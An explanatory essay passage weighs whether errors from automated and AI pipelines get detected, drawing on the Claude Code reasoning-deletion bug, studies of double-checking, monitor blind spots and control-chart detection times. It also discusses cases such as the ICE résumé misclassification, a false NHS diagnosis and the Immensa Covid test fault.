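Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant. While the model works on a task, its earlier reasoning stays in the conversation, so it has a record of why it made each change. On 26 March, engineers released an update to make resuming old sessions cheaper. If a user had been away for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing stored work from the previous turn, which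 probably explains why some users hit their usage limits early.

The update had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which test parts of a program separately), end-to-end tests (which test the whole), automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. If each of these six checks independently caught half of such bugs, one in 64 would pass them all. A company that ships hundreds of changes would still see a few, so one missed bug doesn't prove that the checks shared a weakness.

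The reasons Anthropic gives are better evidence. They describe conditions that affected several checks at once. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, which a quick test is unlikely to include. An unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version customers had. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug even harder to reproduce.

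Users noticed problems, but their reports were hard to interpret. Anthropic had already begun investigating complaints in early March, after it reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning. The two problems affected different users at different times, and at first the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives initially attributed the decline to deliberate changes the company had already announced. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the deletion bug, and they fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after its release. Anthropic credits the users who sent in feedback or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce.

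A third problem followed on 16 April, when Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions. That instruction had passed weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers ran broader tests. One showed a 3% drop in performance, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic also had its AI reviewer re-examine the code changes that had introduced the deletion bug. Claude Opus 4.7, released after the fix, found the bug when it had access to all the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. This is a single bug, which the engineers already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the newer model raised. The result still makes sense, because the bug arose from how three parts of the system worked together, and someone who reads only one part may see nothing wrong. Anthropic has since begun to give its AI reviewer more of the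 surrounding code, and plans to have more staff use the exact version that customers use.

Claude Code's customers watch it work and notice when it starts forgetting things. If a similar bug affected the invoice model, the six checks would miss it just as easily, and no customers would be there to complain.

### Checkers who rely on each other

People may also check less carefully when they know that someone else is checking too. Psychologists call this tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone "social loafing".

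Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, had 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepare medicines in simulated wards with planted errors. Sometimes each nurse checked alone, and sometimes two nurses separately checked the drug, the dose and the other details. The last column gives the formula's prediction for two independent checks.

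| Nurses | One nurse | Two nurses | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

For experienced nurses, the formula was nearly right. For less experienced nurses, adding a second nurse brought no benefit, and the small drop could be due to chance. They found 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which is consistent with social loafing. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

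Real wards rarely follow the procedure this strictly. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes an earlier study of more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital's rules required independent double-checks for nearly 70% of the doses, but only 1% of those checks were independent. In 93%, the nurses shared information as they went, so the second nurse often knew what answer to expect. Double-checking made no measurable difference to the number or severity of errors. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague among the reasons nurses depart from the rules.

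Westbrook, who is campaigning for hospitals to drop mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines, also cites an American children's intensive care unit that did so and saw no increase in errors over 40 months. An earlier review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little evidence to say whether double-checks reduce errors, partly because most studies didn't establish whether the checks were independent. The hospital evidence is therefore strong against double-checking as nurses usually do it, but weaker against two people checking independently.

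People seem to check least carefully when the first checker is reliable. In a document-checking experiment that Cymek reviews, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a very reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. In another experiment, a chemical plant simulation, two people who shared the job of verifying an automated system's decisions verified no more of them in total than one person did alone.

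The reliable first checker can also be a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot marked about 95% correctly but missed five defects near the end. Students who worked alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while those who worked after the robot found 3.3.

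The students with the robot still examined almost all of each board and took their time, but they apparently paid less attention. A manager who monitors how long a clerk spends on each invoice, or whether the clerk opens it, wouldn't notice this. The second check was still worth having. Assuming the students left the robot's correct marks in place, they and the robot together missed less than 2% of all defects.

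### Combinations that have worked

Extra checks caught more errors in the experiments. Panko's groups found 20 percentage points more of the errors than individuals did, and Litvak's 11 reviewers together found 22 more errors than the best of them found alone. The gain from an extra check depends on why the first check misses an error.

When people miss errors because their attention lapses, a second person doing the same job can be very effective. Cymek had 60 people search for the letter E in blurred pictures made to resemble mammograms. Only one picture in ten contained any. People who worked alone found 40% of the letters. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, but neither saw the other's results. The pairs' combined findings included 71% of the letters, slightly more than the 64% the formula predicts from the 40% found by people working alone.

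All the targets were the same letter, and several participants found each of them, so none was beyond people's abilities. One person's lapse also has little to do with another's. With misfiled pump repairs, though, if neither the first clerk nor the second knows the rule that separates repairs from new equipment, both will miss the same invoices.

Hiding the first inspector's results is an easy precaution, though it may not always be necessary. In a second experiment, second inspectors who saw marks from a reliable first inspector spent 7.0 seconds on each picture, compared with 8.9 seconds for people who thought they were first. But when the marks stopped in the last quarter of the test, the second inspectors found about as many letters as people working alone. Cymek suggests that relaxing is a bigger danger when people are also doing other tasks, as the clerk is.

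When the first check misses errors because it lacks information or ability, the second check has to supply what was missing. Zubeldia and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.7 the same instructions with and without tools, such as the ability to run code. On the astrophysics papers, Claude found 91% of numerical errors with tools and 79% without, and 71% of mathematical errors with tools and 55% without. It found no more of the general errors, such as contradictions between the abstract and the rest of the paper, where the tools were of little use.

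The same pattern appeared with misquoted sources. A system called Skepthical, which must fetch each cited paper and compare it with the claim, found 47% of the false citations in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, where the models' built-in knowledge of the literature seems better. Skepthical also combines models from three companies, which may account for part of its lead elsewhere.

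People and simple software can complement each other too. In Anderson's spreadsheet experiment, auditing programs were much better than people at finding numbers stored as text, while only people found any of the mistyped data.

More checks also produce more false alarms, and the formula applies to those as well. A check that wrongly flags 5% of correct invoices would raise 99 false alarms on a day with 1,980 correct ones. Three independent checks of this kind would wrongly flag about 282, and someone would have to separate up to 20 real errors from these false alarms. AI reviewers can create the same problem. Litvak's best one made 512 comments on ten papers and found 71 planted errors, but nobody has established how many of its other comments were right. The problem may be manageable, because for most of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, less than 10% of the objections to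 unaltered papers were false alarms. But when Jayaram and colleagues surveyed authors who had used Google's tool before a machine-learning conference, only 65% said that its comments were mostly or entirely grounded in fact.

The invoice company could therefore get more from one new kind of check than from a second clerk or model that sees the same invoice. For example, checking the invoice against a list of machines the company already owns would show that the pump is two years old, so the bill is probably for a repair.

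## What automated monitoring notices

People can't carefully read 2,000 invoices a day, so most ledger entries go unread. The argument's fourth premise is that automated monitoring detects errors in the entries nobody reviews. A monitor is a program that regularly measures something about a pipeline and alerts staff when the result looks abnormal.

### What monitors measure

Most pipeline monitors answer one of four questions:

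- Did the job run? If the model's server crashes overnight, the morning's entries are missing and the monitor raises an alert.
- Does the data have the right format? A date with letters in it or a category that doesn't exist fails this test.
- Is the volume normal? If the scanner skips half of the post, 1,000 entries arrive instead of 2,000.
- Is the distribution normal? If the model suddenly files everything under "travel", the share of each category changes drastically.

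A pump repair misfiled under "equipment" passes all four tests because the job ran, "equipment" is a valid category, one invoice produced one entry, and a single extra entry barely changes the category's share.

Large cloud services have similar monitors. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, describe programs that track processor load, response times and the number of requests handled, or that send test requests to check that a service responds. One monitor at Microsoft raises a serious alert if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour, but it counts a call that returns the wrong category as a success.

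Comparing the outputs with the right answers would be better, but the right answers are rarely available in time. The invoice company, for example, uses the model because it doesn't have the right category for every invoice as it arrives. Shreya Shankar and a co-author cite the lack of real-time feedback on predictions as one reason machine-learning systems are hard to maintain once they are in use.

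Format checks are still worth having because they can catch many incorrect data types, such as text where a program expects a number. *Data pipeline quality* (Foidl, Golendukhina and colleagues, 2024) examined 600 reported problems from 11 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that incorrect data types were the most common cause of data problems, at 33%. But the sample contains only problems that somebody noticed and reported, so it probably underrepresents plausible wrong values.

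The same study found that 35% of the data problems were in the cleaning stage, where a pipeline removes errors and inconsistencies. Filling in missing values with estimates, a standard cleaning technique, can make an error harder to detect, because a format check would catch a blank field but accept an estimate.

### Gray failure

Suppose a monitor sends a server a short test message every ten seconds. The server's disk has become so slow that customers' requests time out, but answering the test message doesn't use the disk. The server therefore answers every time, and the monitor reports that it is healthy.

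In a "gray failure", an application has problems because of a component it depends on, while the failure detector reports that the component is fine. Huang and colleagues used the term in 2017 and considered gray failure the cause of most cloud incidents, according to Wu's summary in *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026).

Lou, Jing and Huang (2022), in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, distinguish gray failures from silent semantic violations, which are harder to detect. General methods, such as looking for timeouts and error messages, can still find a gray failure. In a silent semantic violation, the system breaks one of its guarantees without any such sign, so a monitor can detect the failure only if someone has specified that guarantee in advance. The misfiled pump repair is a silent semantic violation.

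The researchers studied nine widely used systems that run across many machines, including databases and file systems. They randomly sampled the systems' public bug reports and found 747 potential failures in real use. On average, 39% of a system's failures were silent violations, with a range from 20% to 57%. Developers gave 45% of the silent violations one of the two highest priorities, compared with about 23% of all the sampled failures.

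Lou and colleagues then studied 109 silent failures. In 73% of them, the developers already had at least one test for the guarantee the system violated. The tests missed the failures because they used a different configuration, a different order of events or conditions in which nothing else had gone wrong.

Many guarantees also have to hold for a long time. The file system HDFS, for example, keeps several copies of each block of data and is supposed to spread them over more than one rack of servers, so that losing a rack doesn't destroy them all. In one case it placed the copies correctly, but after some machines failed, all the copies of a block were on the same rack. A check when the data was stored would have passed. In 40% of the cases, the system likewise met its guarantee at first and violated it later.

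In the 34 cases where users explained clearly how they had noticed the problem, the sign always came from something other than the failed operation. About a third saw errors in other requests, and the rest saw something odd in logs, files or the speed of other tasks. Users of the Cassandra database noticed deletion markers in a table from which they had never deleted anything. They stopped the data transfer they were running and said they had been "quite lucky".

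These 34 cases show that when monitors fail, finding the error can depend on someone happening to look in the right place. They aren't evidence of how often monitors succeed, because the researchers collected failures that users had reported and left out those with clear error signals.

Better monitors are possible for promises that programmers can write down. MongoDB, the system with the lowest share of silent failures, leaves many of its internal checks on in normal use, so some violations crash it instead of passing silently. Lou and colleagues also built a tool that works out rules from a system's old tests and enforces them while the system runs. It detected six of seven later failures and slowed the systems by an average of 1.27%. A later tool, described in *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025), detected 15 of 20 reproduced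 failures.

The invoice company could use the same approach to check a rule such as "every invoice has exactly one entry in the ledger", but not "every repair is filed under repairs", because the checking program would itself have to classify the invoices correctly.

### Who discovers incidents

The largest set of figures on who or what first recognised an error comes from Microsoft. Chen and colleagues analysed incidents in its cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024, including hundreds of thousands that involved generative AI. People such as engineers and customers were the first to report 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other services.

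Monitors therefore detected about 62% of the AI incidents and 86% of the others, which is good evidence that the premise holds for ordinary breakdowns. But among the serious AI incidents that the researchers examined individually, only 14.5% involved invalid output from a service that otherwise seemed to work, and users often had to report those. The rest were slow or unavailable services (49.8%) and failures to set up a model or its computing resources (35.7%). The paper doesn't give a separate detection rate for invalid output.

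Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between AI and other services partly to immaturity. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from ones designed for other software. Monitoring may well have improved since February 2024. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported for AI services, compared with 3.8% for other services. Incidents that neither a person nor a monitor noticed aren't in the database, so the true share that monitors detected must be lower than the recorded share.

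*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviews the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with the pipeline running across many machines. In a conference talk that cites this work, McGlohon (2021) lists the usual causes as poorly tested updates, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems. These problems tend to slow or stop a pipeline, so ordinary monitors have a good chance of catching them.

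A slow decline in prediction quality is less likely to be recorded as an outage. In *ML Outage Fable* (2021), Underwood, the Google engineer who co-wrote the outage study, argues that model quality is hard to monitor and that many incidents "are detected first in public" as a result. Underwood bases this on experience and gives no count of incidents.

### How long a chart takes to detect 20 invoices a day

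Of the four methods, only monitoring the distribution might detect the misfiled invoices, because many small errors in the same direction change a category's share. Statisticians worked out long ago how long it takes to detect such a change.

Suppose "equipment" normally receives 10% of the invoices, or 200 a day. The share varies from day to day with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of one percentage point. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.67 points, even if every invoice had exactly a 10% chance of being for equipment. Now the model starts to misfile 20 other invoices a day under "equipment", which raises the average share to 11%.

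The usual tool is a control chart. A program plots each day's share and raises an alert if the share falls outside fixed limits. The standard version, called a three-sigma chart, sets the limits three standard deviations on either side of the average, here at 7% and 13%. If the shares follow a normal distribution, a process that hasn't changed crosses a limit on 0.27% of days, which is about one false alarm every 370 working days.

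Once the average has risen to 11%, the upper limit is only two standard deviations away. The chance of crossing a limit on any given day is then about 2.28%, and the average wait for an alert is

1 ÷ 0.0228 ≈ 44 working days

By then the ledger contains about 880 wrong entries. The wait also varies widely. The chart has a 10% chance (0.9772¹⁰⁰) of raising no alert in the first 100 working days, by which time the ledger contains 2,000 wrong entries.

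If the model misfiles only ten invoices a day, the average shifts by half a point and the wait before anyone notices rises to 155 working days. By then the model has made about 1,550 wrong entries, more than the larger error produces before it is noticed.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small shifts sooner because it adds up the deviations instead of judging each day separately. Let *yₜ* be the number of standard deviations by which the share on day *t* exceeds its normal average. The program keeps a running total *Sₜ*, which starts at zero:

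*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *yₜ* − ½)

The monitor raises an alert when the total exceeds 5, and it keeps a second total for shares that are too low. Subtracting ½ each day keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. If the shares on the first three days are 11%, 10.5% and 12%, then *y* is 1, 0.5 and 2, and the total is 0.5, 0.5 and 2. After a shift of one point, the total grows by an average of about half a point per day, so it takes around ten days to reach 5.

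The table compares the two charts. The waiting times come from the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, except those for the smallest shift, which come from *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, an article by the statistics software maker JMP. The two sources give nearly the same times for the shifts they both cover. Each number of wrong entries is the waiting time multiplied by the daily errors.

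| Misfiled per day | Shift in share | Three-sigma chart | Wrong entries by then | CUSUM chart | Wrong entries by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 points | 281 days | 1,400 | 139 days | 700 |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 155 days | 1,550 | 38 days | 380 |
| 20 | 1 point | 44 days | 880 | 10 days | 210 |
| 40 | 2 points | 6.3 days | 250 | 4.0 days | 160 |
| 60 | 3 points | 2.0 days | 120 | 2.6 days | 150 |

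With a three-sigma chart, the total damage peaks at around ten errors a day and is slightly lower below that rate, because there are so few errors. The CUSUM chart is much better at detecting small shifts and slightly worse at detecting very large ones, so companies often run both, according to the textbook.

The improvement doesn't increase false alarms at these settings. The CUSUM chart gives one about every 465 days, less often than the three-sigma chart does. An alert level below 5 would detect shifts sooner but give more false alarms.

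False alarms become a problem when there are many charts. A company with 30 cost categories needs 30 charts, and even with CUSUM it would get a false alarm about every three weeks. This is manageable, but someone has to open invoices to investigate each alarm, because the chart shows only that the share has moved, and a real change in what the company buys looks the same as a fault in the model.

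These waiting times are also close to a best case, because they assume the company knows the normal average and standard deviation exactly, one day's share doesn't depend on the previous day's, and nothing else changes. Real spending rises at the end of the financial year and falls in August. If the company sets up the chart after the model has started to misfile, the chart will treat the wrong share as normal. And if the model files ten repairs as equipment and ten pieces of equipment as repairs, neither share changes, so the chart doesn't detect the errors.

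Charting each supplier separately can make a fault much easier to detect. Suppose all 20 misfiled invoices come from one large supplier that has changed the layout of its bills. This supplier sends 50 invoices a day, of which about five are normally for equipment, with a standard deviation of about two. A jump to 25 is a shift of more than nine standard deviations, so this supplier's chart would almost certainly raise an alert on the first day. But a company with 500 suppliers would then have 500 charts and, at the three-sigma rate, more than one false alarm per working day. It could chart only its largest suppliers, which would still catch this fault but not one spread across many small suppliers.

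### Twenty-two silent failures in one AI system

The control-chart calculation assumes that the monitor works. Wu's study of a personal assistant records what happens when it doesn't. The assistant has run on a single computer since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs. Language models summarise notes, articles and conversations, and the system sends the results to its owner as chat messages. By June it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks of its configuration and behaviour.

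Wu wrote a full account of each of the 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June in which the system failed while all the automated indicators stayed green. The detection delay, measured from the first wrong output to its recognition as an error, ranged from 13 hours to 60 days.

In the 13-hour case, the assistant saved a note about a finished task in HEARTBEAT.md, a file name the surrounding software reserved for control instructions. Because the file was no longer empty, the model answered every message with a fixed code meaning that nothing needed attention. Another component removed that code before delivery, so the owner received no replies, even though every component worked as designed.

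In the 60-day case, a backup to an external disk kept failing because the operating system denied access. The diagnostic tools also lacked permission, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty results as normal. Wu ruled out six explanations before finding the right one in the operating system's log.

Several monitors had failed silently themselves:

- A program looked for the code of each check in one field of a file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. The program ran an empty instruction for each of them, which can never fail, and reported for months that they had passed.
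- A summary counted the checks that had failed but not those that had crashed, so it announced that all the rules held when many checks weren't working.
- A monitoring script stopped and stayed off for seven days because nothing monitored the script.

Wu discovered the 67 empty checks only when a new check didn't react to a planted fault. A green indicator on a dashboard can mean either that a test found no errors or that it never ran.

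Other alerts arrived but were of no use. On two consecutive days, the evening summary failed because a backup model provider's free allowance had run out, but the error message was "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The provider's reply included the reason, but each of three programs passed on less of the explanation than it had received.

In the strangest incidents, a language model turned an error into news. One nightly job asks a model to pick out important signals from about 290 notes, and a second request combines them into an analysis. A malformed character in one text made the first request fail with "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". Because of a logging mistake, the program saved this error message where the signals should have been. The model in the second step treated the resulting collection of error messages as material about technical trouble and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis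 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The owner received it as an ordinary daily briefing.

Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". A language model carries on where ordinary software would often stop, so a later step that uses one can hide an earlier error. Four of the 22 incidents were of this type, although one involved a simple backup program, not a model, that output leftover headings as a weekly review. The most important repair for the Hugging Face case was a one-line change that sent the error messages to a separate channel.

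People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing something odd, such as a summary that seemed shallow or an analysis that hadn't arrived. Wu made this a routine, spending half an hour a week reading the system's messages as a user would, and these readings continued to find more than the automated checks did. Wu also had a language model criticise the previous day's output. The model found real faults, including an invented claim, but once reported that a text had been cut short when it hadn't.

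The automated checks were much better at preventing repeats than at catching problems the first time. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks already in place could not have caught 13 of them and could have partly caught the other two. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks Wu added afterwards would have blocked at least half of the routes to a recurrence in 13 of the 15.

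The study has serious limits. It covers one system over eight weeks, and its owner ran the system and classified the incidents. Claude helped build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper, and nobody independent checked the classification. Wu included only failures that the tests had missed, so the tests' poor results are unsurprising. That selection also explains why 70% is so much higher than Microsoft's 38.3%, since Microsoft's incidents included obvious breakdowns. Neither figure includes failures that nobody has noticed yet.

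Wu also admits to being an unusually attentive operator, which matters more for an internal pipeline than the exact percentage. The assistant wrote its messages for a person who read them nearly every day and knew what they should contain. A ledger entry goes to another program, and if nobody reads it, errors can't be caught the way most of Wu's silent failures were.

### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

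A large company with professional engineers can have problems comparable to those of one person with a home-made assistant, as Anthropic did in 2025. Between early August and early September, three separate faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. This was seven months before the Claude Code fault that passed six kinds of checks.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 were affected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

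Of the three, odd characters are the easiest to detect automatically, because a program can look for letters from the wrong alphabet. An answer that is merely worse than it should have been has no such obvious sign. A typical monitor would have recorded that a request arrived, the model responded and the text was of normal length.

Anthropic's evaluations, which test the model on known tasks, didn't detect the decline that users were reporting. Willison's blog post about the incident, *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that this was partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". If the model makes an error halfway through a task and then corrects it, a test that scores only the final result shows no change, although a user who watched it happen would be annoyed.

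The size of the effect may also have mattered. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model normally solves 80% of test tasks and that a fault lowers this to 70% for the 16% of requests it affects. The overall score falls by 1.6 points. On a test with 500 tasks, chance produces a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so a single run wouldn't be enough to distinguish the fault from bad luck. Combining many runs could be enough, for the same reason that a CUSUM chart detects small, sustained shifts better than a three-sigma chart.

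Users noticed the problems before the evaluations detected them. InfoQ reports that the problems at first looked like normal variation in performance. Users' complaints didn't point to a single cause, because three faults with different symptoms were active at overlapping times and Claude runs on three kinds of hardware. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find and reproduce the bad answers.

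According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic added on 12 September that one of the faults also affected another model, Opus 3. Ten minutes later, it announced that it had identified the causes and put countermeasures in place. It closed the incident on 17 September, about six weeks after the trouble began. The Decoder reports that Anthropic conceded the problems had gone unnoticed inside the company for too long.

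Anthropic had millions of users at the time, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial copy of its report. Many read Claude's answers closely because they had asked the questions, and some complained. It still took weeks to establish that anything was wrong. The invoice model's output has at most a few dozen readers, and nearly all of them look only at the totals.

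## Whether the people affected report the error

The argument's fifth premise is that people affected by an error report it. Claude's users reported errors in 2025 before Anthropic's own tests had detected anything. But they were reading Claude's answers directly, whereas someone affected by a backend error usually sees only what another system later does with the faulty output.

A complaint that leads to a correction has five requirements:

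1. The person sees the wrong result, or something it causes.
2. The person knows the right answer or can find it out.
3. The person suspects an error and not, for example, a decision nobody told them about.
4. The person has a way to report it.
5. Someone with the power to investigate believes the report.

Let *p*₁ be the share of affected people who meet the first requirement, *p*₂ the share of those who also meet the second, and so on. The share whose complaint leads to an investigation is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅. If each share is 80%, only 33% of the people affected make a complaint that leads to an investigation. If each is 50%, 3% do.

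Backend automation mainly keeps people from meeting the first requirement, because its output goes into a database they never see. It also makes the other requirements harder to meet. A letter may give a decision without the data behind it, so the person can't tell which fact is wrong. The office that sent the letter probably doesn't run the software, and the clerk who answers the phone may look up the same wrong record and conclude that the letter was right.

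### Recruits on the wrong training course

In January 2026, NBC News reported, citing two unnamed officials, that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used an AI tool to sort applicants' résumés. Applicants with police experience needed only a four-week online course, while everyone else was supposed to attend an eight-week course at a federal academy in Georgia that covered immigration law and firearms. According to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, the tool assigned the short course to everyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", including people who had only written that they hoped to become ICE officers.

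ICE noticed the error in mid-autumn 2025, more than a month into its recruitment drive, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie's Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error*. By then the tool had classified most new applicants as experienced officers. ICE began checking résumés by hand and calling misclassified recruits back to the academy. Officials didn't know how many recruits had received too little training, or how many of those had already gone out to make arrests. They thought field offices had probably given the recruits some further instruction.

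The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, gave The Daily Beast a milder account, saying that the fault affected 200 of 12,000 hires, that all 200 had reported to the academy for full training, and that nobody had started enforcement work without appropriate training. It also expected more than 85% of the new hires to be experienced officers. If so, most of the tool's "experienced" labels could have been correct. Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training* treats the deployment of undertrained officers as a fact, with only their number unknown, but the public accounts don't settle whether any were deployed.

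The reports also don't explain how the error was discovered. One official said only that ICE "found out", and none credits a recruit with reporting it. A former compliance officer would have known that he had never worked for the police, but he might not have seen the tool's label, and he could have assumed that ICE considered his experience sufficient. He also had little reason to ask for a longer course far from home. The people he might later arrest had much more reason to care about his training, but they couldn't see his file.

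### A false diagnosis that a patient caught

A healthy London man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, though he didn't have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traces the letter to his medical record. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but an AI tool called Annie, which summarises incoming documents for doctors' practices, had produced an entry listing chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses. The entry named the hospital as "Health Hospital", on Care Road in "Health City".

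A member of staff was supposed to check each summary. According to an NHS representative, the reviewer spotted the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. No later step in the practice's procedure caught the mistake. The screening invitation was presumably based on the false entry.

The patient knew he did not have diabetes, but he nearly didn't pursue the error. He worried briefly, then decided the letter was an administrative mistake. He happened to have a routine blood test the next day, and the nurse asked about the diagnosis. They looked at the record together and found the AI-generated summaries. He then requested his full records and found the entry that had introduced the diabetes. Nolan gives no dates for the summary or the letter, so the detection delay is unknown, but it was at least the time it took the practice to file the entry and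 the screening service to send an invitation.

The false record of heart disease was discovered only because the same entry also mentioned diabetes. Patients recorded as having diabetes go on a screening list and receive letters. If the entry had contained only the heart condition, the patient might have learned of it when a doctor refused him a drug or an insurer asked for his records. An NHS employee told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might not have realised anything was wrong.

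Patients seem to be better placed to catch errors in notes of their own consultations. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes an August 2026 warning from Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, about software that listens to consultations and writes the notes and letters. Patients are often the ones who notice the errors. They can compare what was written with what they remember, and many receive the letter. Omissions are harder for them to catch. One summary left out a consultant's instruction to ask for a repeat prescription for migraine medicine, and a patient who had also forgotten the instruction could easily miss that.

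### Covid tests that contradicted each other

In autumn 2021, thousands of people in England could compare a wrong Covid test result with an earlier one, and many of them complained, but it took weeks for the right people to believe them. People who tested positive with a rapid test, which they could do at home, were supposed to confirm it with a PCR test, in which a laboratory looks for the virus's genetic material. From 2 September, a private laboratory in Wolverhampton run by Immensa reported many infected people as negative because its staff had set the wrong threshold for the amount of virus that counts as a positive result. No AI was involved, but nothing about a false result showed that it was wrong, because negative results are ordinary.

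The UK government's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation* gives the chronology:

- On 8 September, health officials logged a school in Bristol where 62 people had tested positive on rapid tests and 60 of them had negative PCR results.
- By 16 September, calls about such contradictions to the national Covid helpline were increasing.
- On 22 September, staff at a test site in Weston-super-Mare pointed out that the share of positive results had dropped since their samples started going to Wolverhampton.
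- On 24 September, NHS Test and Trace, which ran the testing programme, told officials and clinicians that people should go by the PCR result.
- On 30 September, a local team or test site again named the laboratory as a possible cause.
- On 12 October, the government suspended testing there.

The suspension came 40 days after the first samples, 34 days after the report from Bristol and 20 days after someone first named the laboratory. An internal review attributed the delay largely to the assumption that "it could not possibly be the laboratories or PCR tests". The advisers assumed the rapid tests were at fault.

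That was a reasonable guess for a single complaint. Fetzer (2021), in *Measuring the Epidemiological Impact of a False Negative*, found from public data that about 9% of positive rapid tests were followed by a negative PCR result before the fault. But at that rate, a group of 62 should include five or six contradictions, not 60. A faulty batch of rapid tests could also have explained the school's results, since a contradiction doesn't show which test was wrong. To find out which, someone had to retest the same people at another laboratory or compare the laboratories.

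The data for that comparison already existed. Nationally, the share of positive rapid tests followed by a negative PCR result doubled to 18%, which Fetzer says experts could see in the official statistics. The Wolverhampton laboratory's daily share of positives jumped from 0.4% to as much as 18.9% in late September and then fell back to 0.4%, but nobody monitoring the laboratories noticed. Concerns about patient data made matching rapid-test and laboratory results for named people take longer than it should have. Analysts did not show until 7 October that the contradictions were concentrated in the south-west. A comparison of laboratories then revealed the cause within five days.

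Public Health Wales had doubted the same laboratory's results in early 2021, when the laboratory seemed to report too many positives. NHS Test and Trace asked Immensa for an explanation and passed on the company's answer without adding its own analysis. Welsh officials sent a more detailed report in April, and neither side can find a reply.

*Epidemiological impact of a large number of false negative SARS-CoV-2 test results* (Hounsome, Herr and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 39,000 false negatives led to roughly 55,000 additional infections. Many of the newly infected couldn't have complained about the faulty test because it was someone else's. People who took a PCR test without a rapid test first had nothing to contradict a negative result, and most of them were hoping for one.

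### Fraud findings in Michigan

Two older government systems, neither of which used a language model, show what can happen when errors hurt people badly enough to give them a strong reason to complain. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a program called MiDAS decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently.

*Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, an opinion from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, summarises the plaintiffs' account of how MiDAS worked. The program spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over its weeks. If someone earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the other seven, the program divided $6,000 by 13 and recorded about $462 for every week, so the seven truthful reports looked false. It then sent the person an online questionnaire. Anyone who didn't answer within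 ten days was found guilty of fraud by default and had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount.

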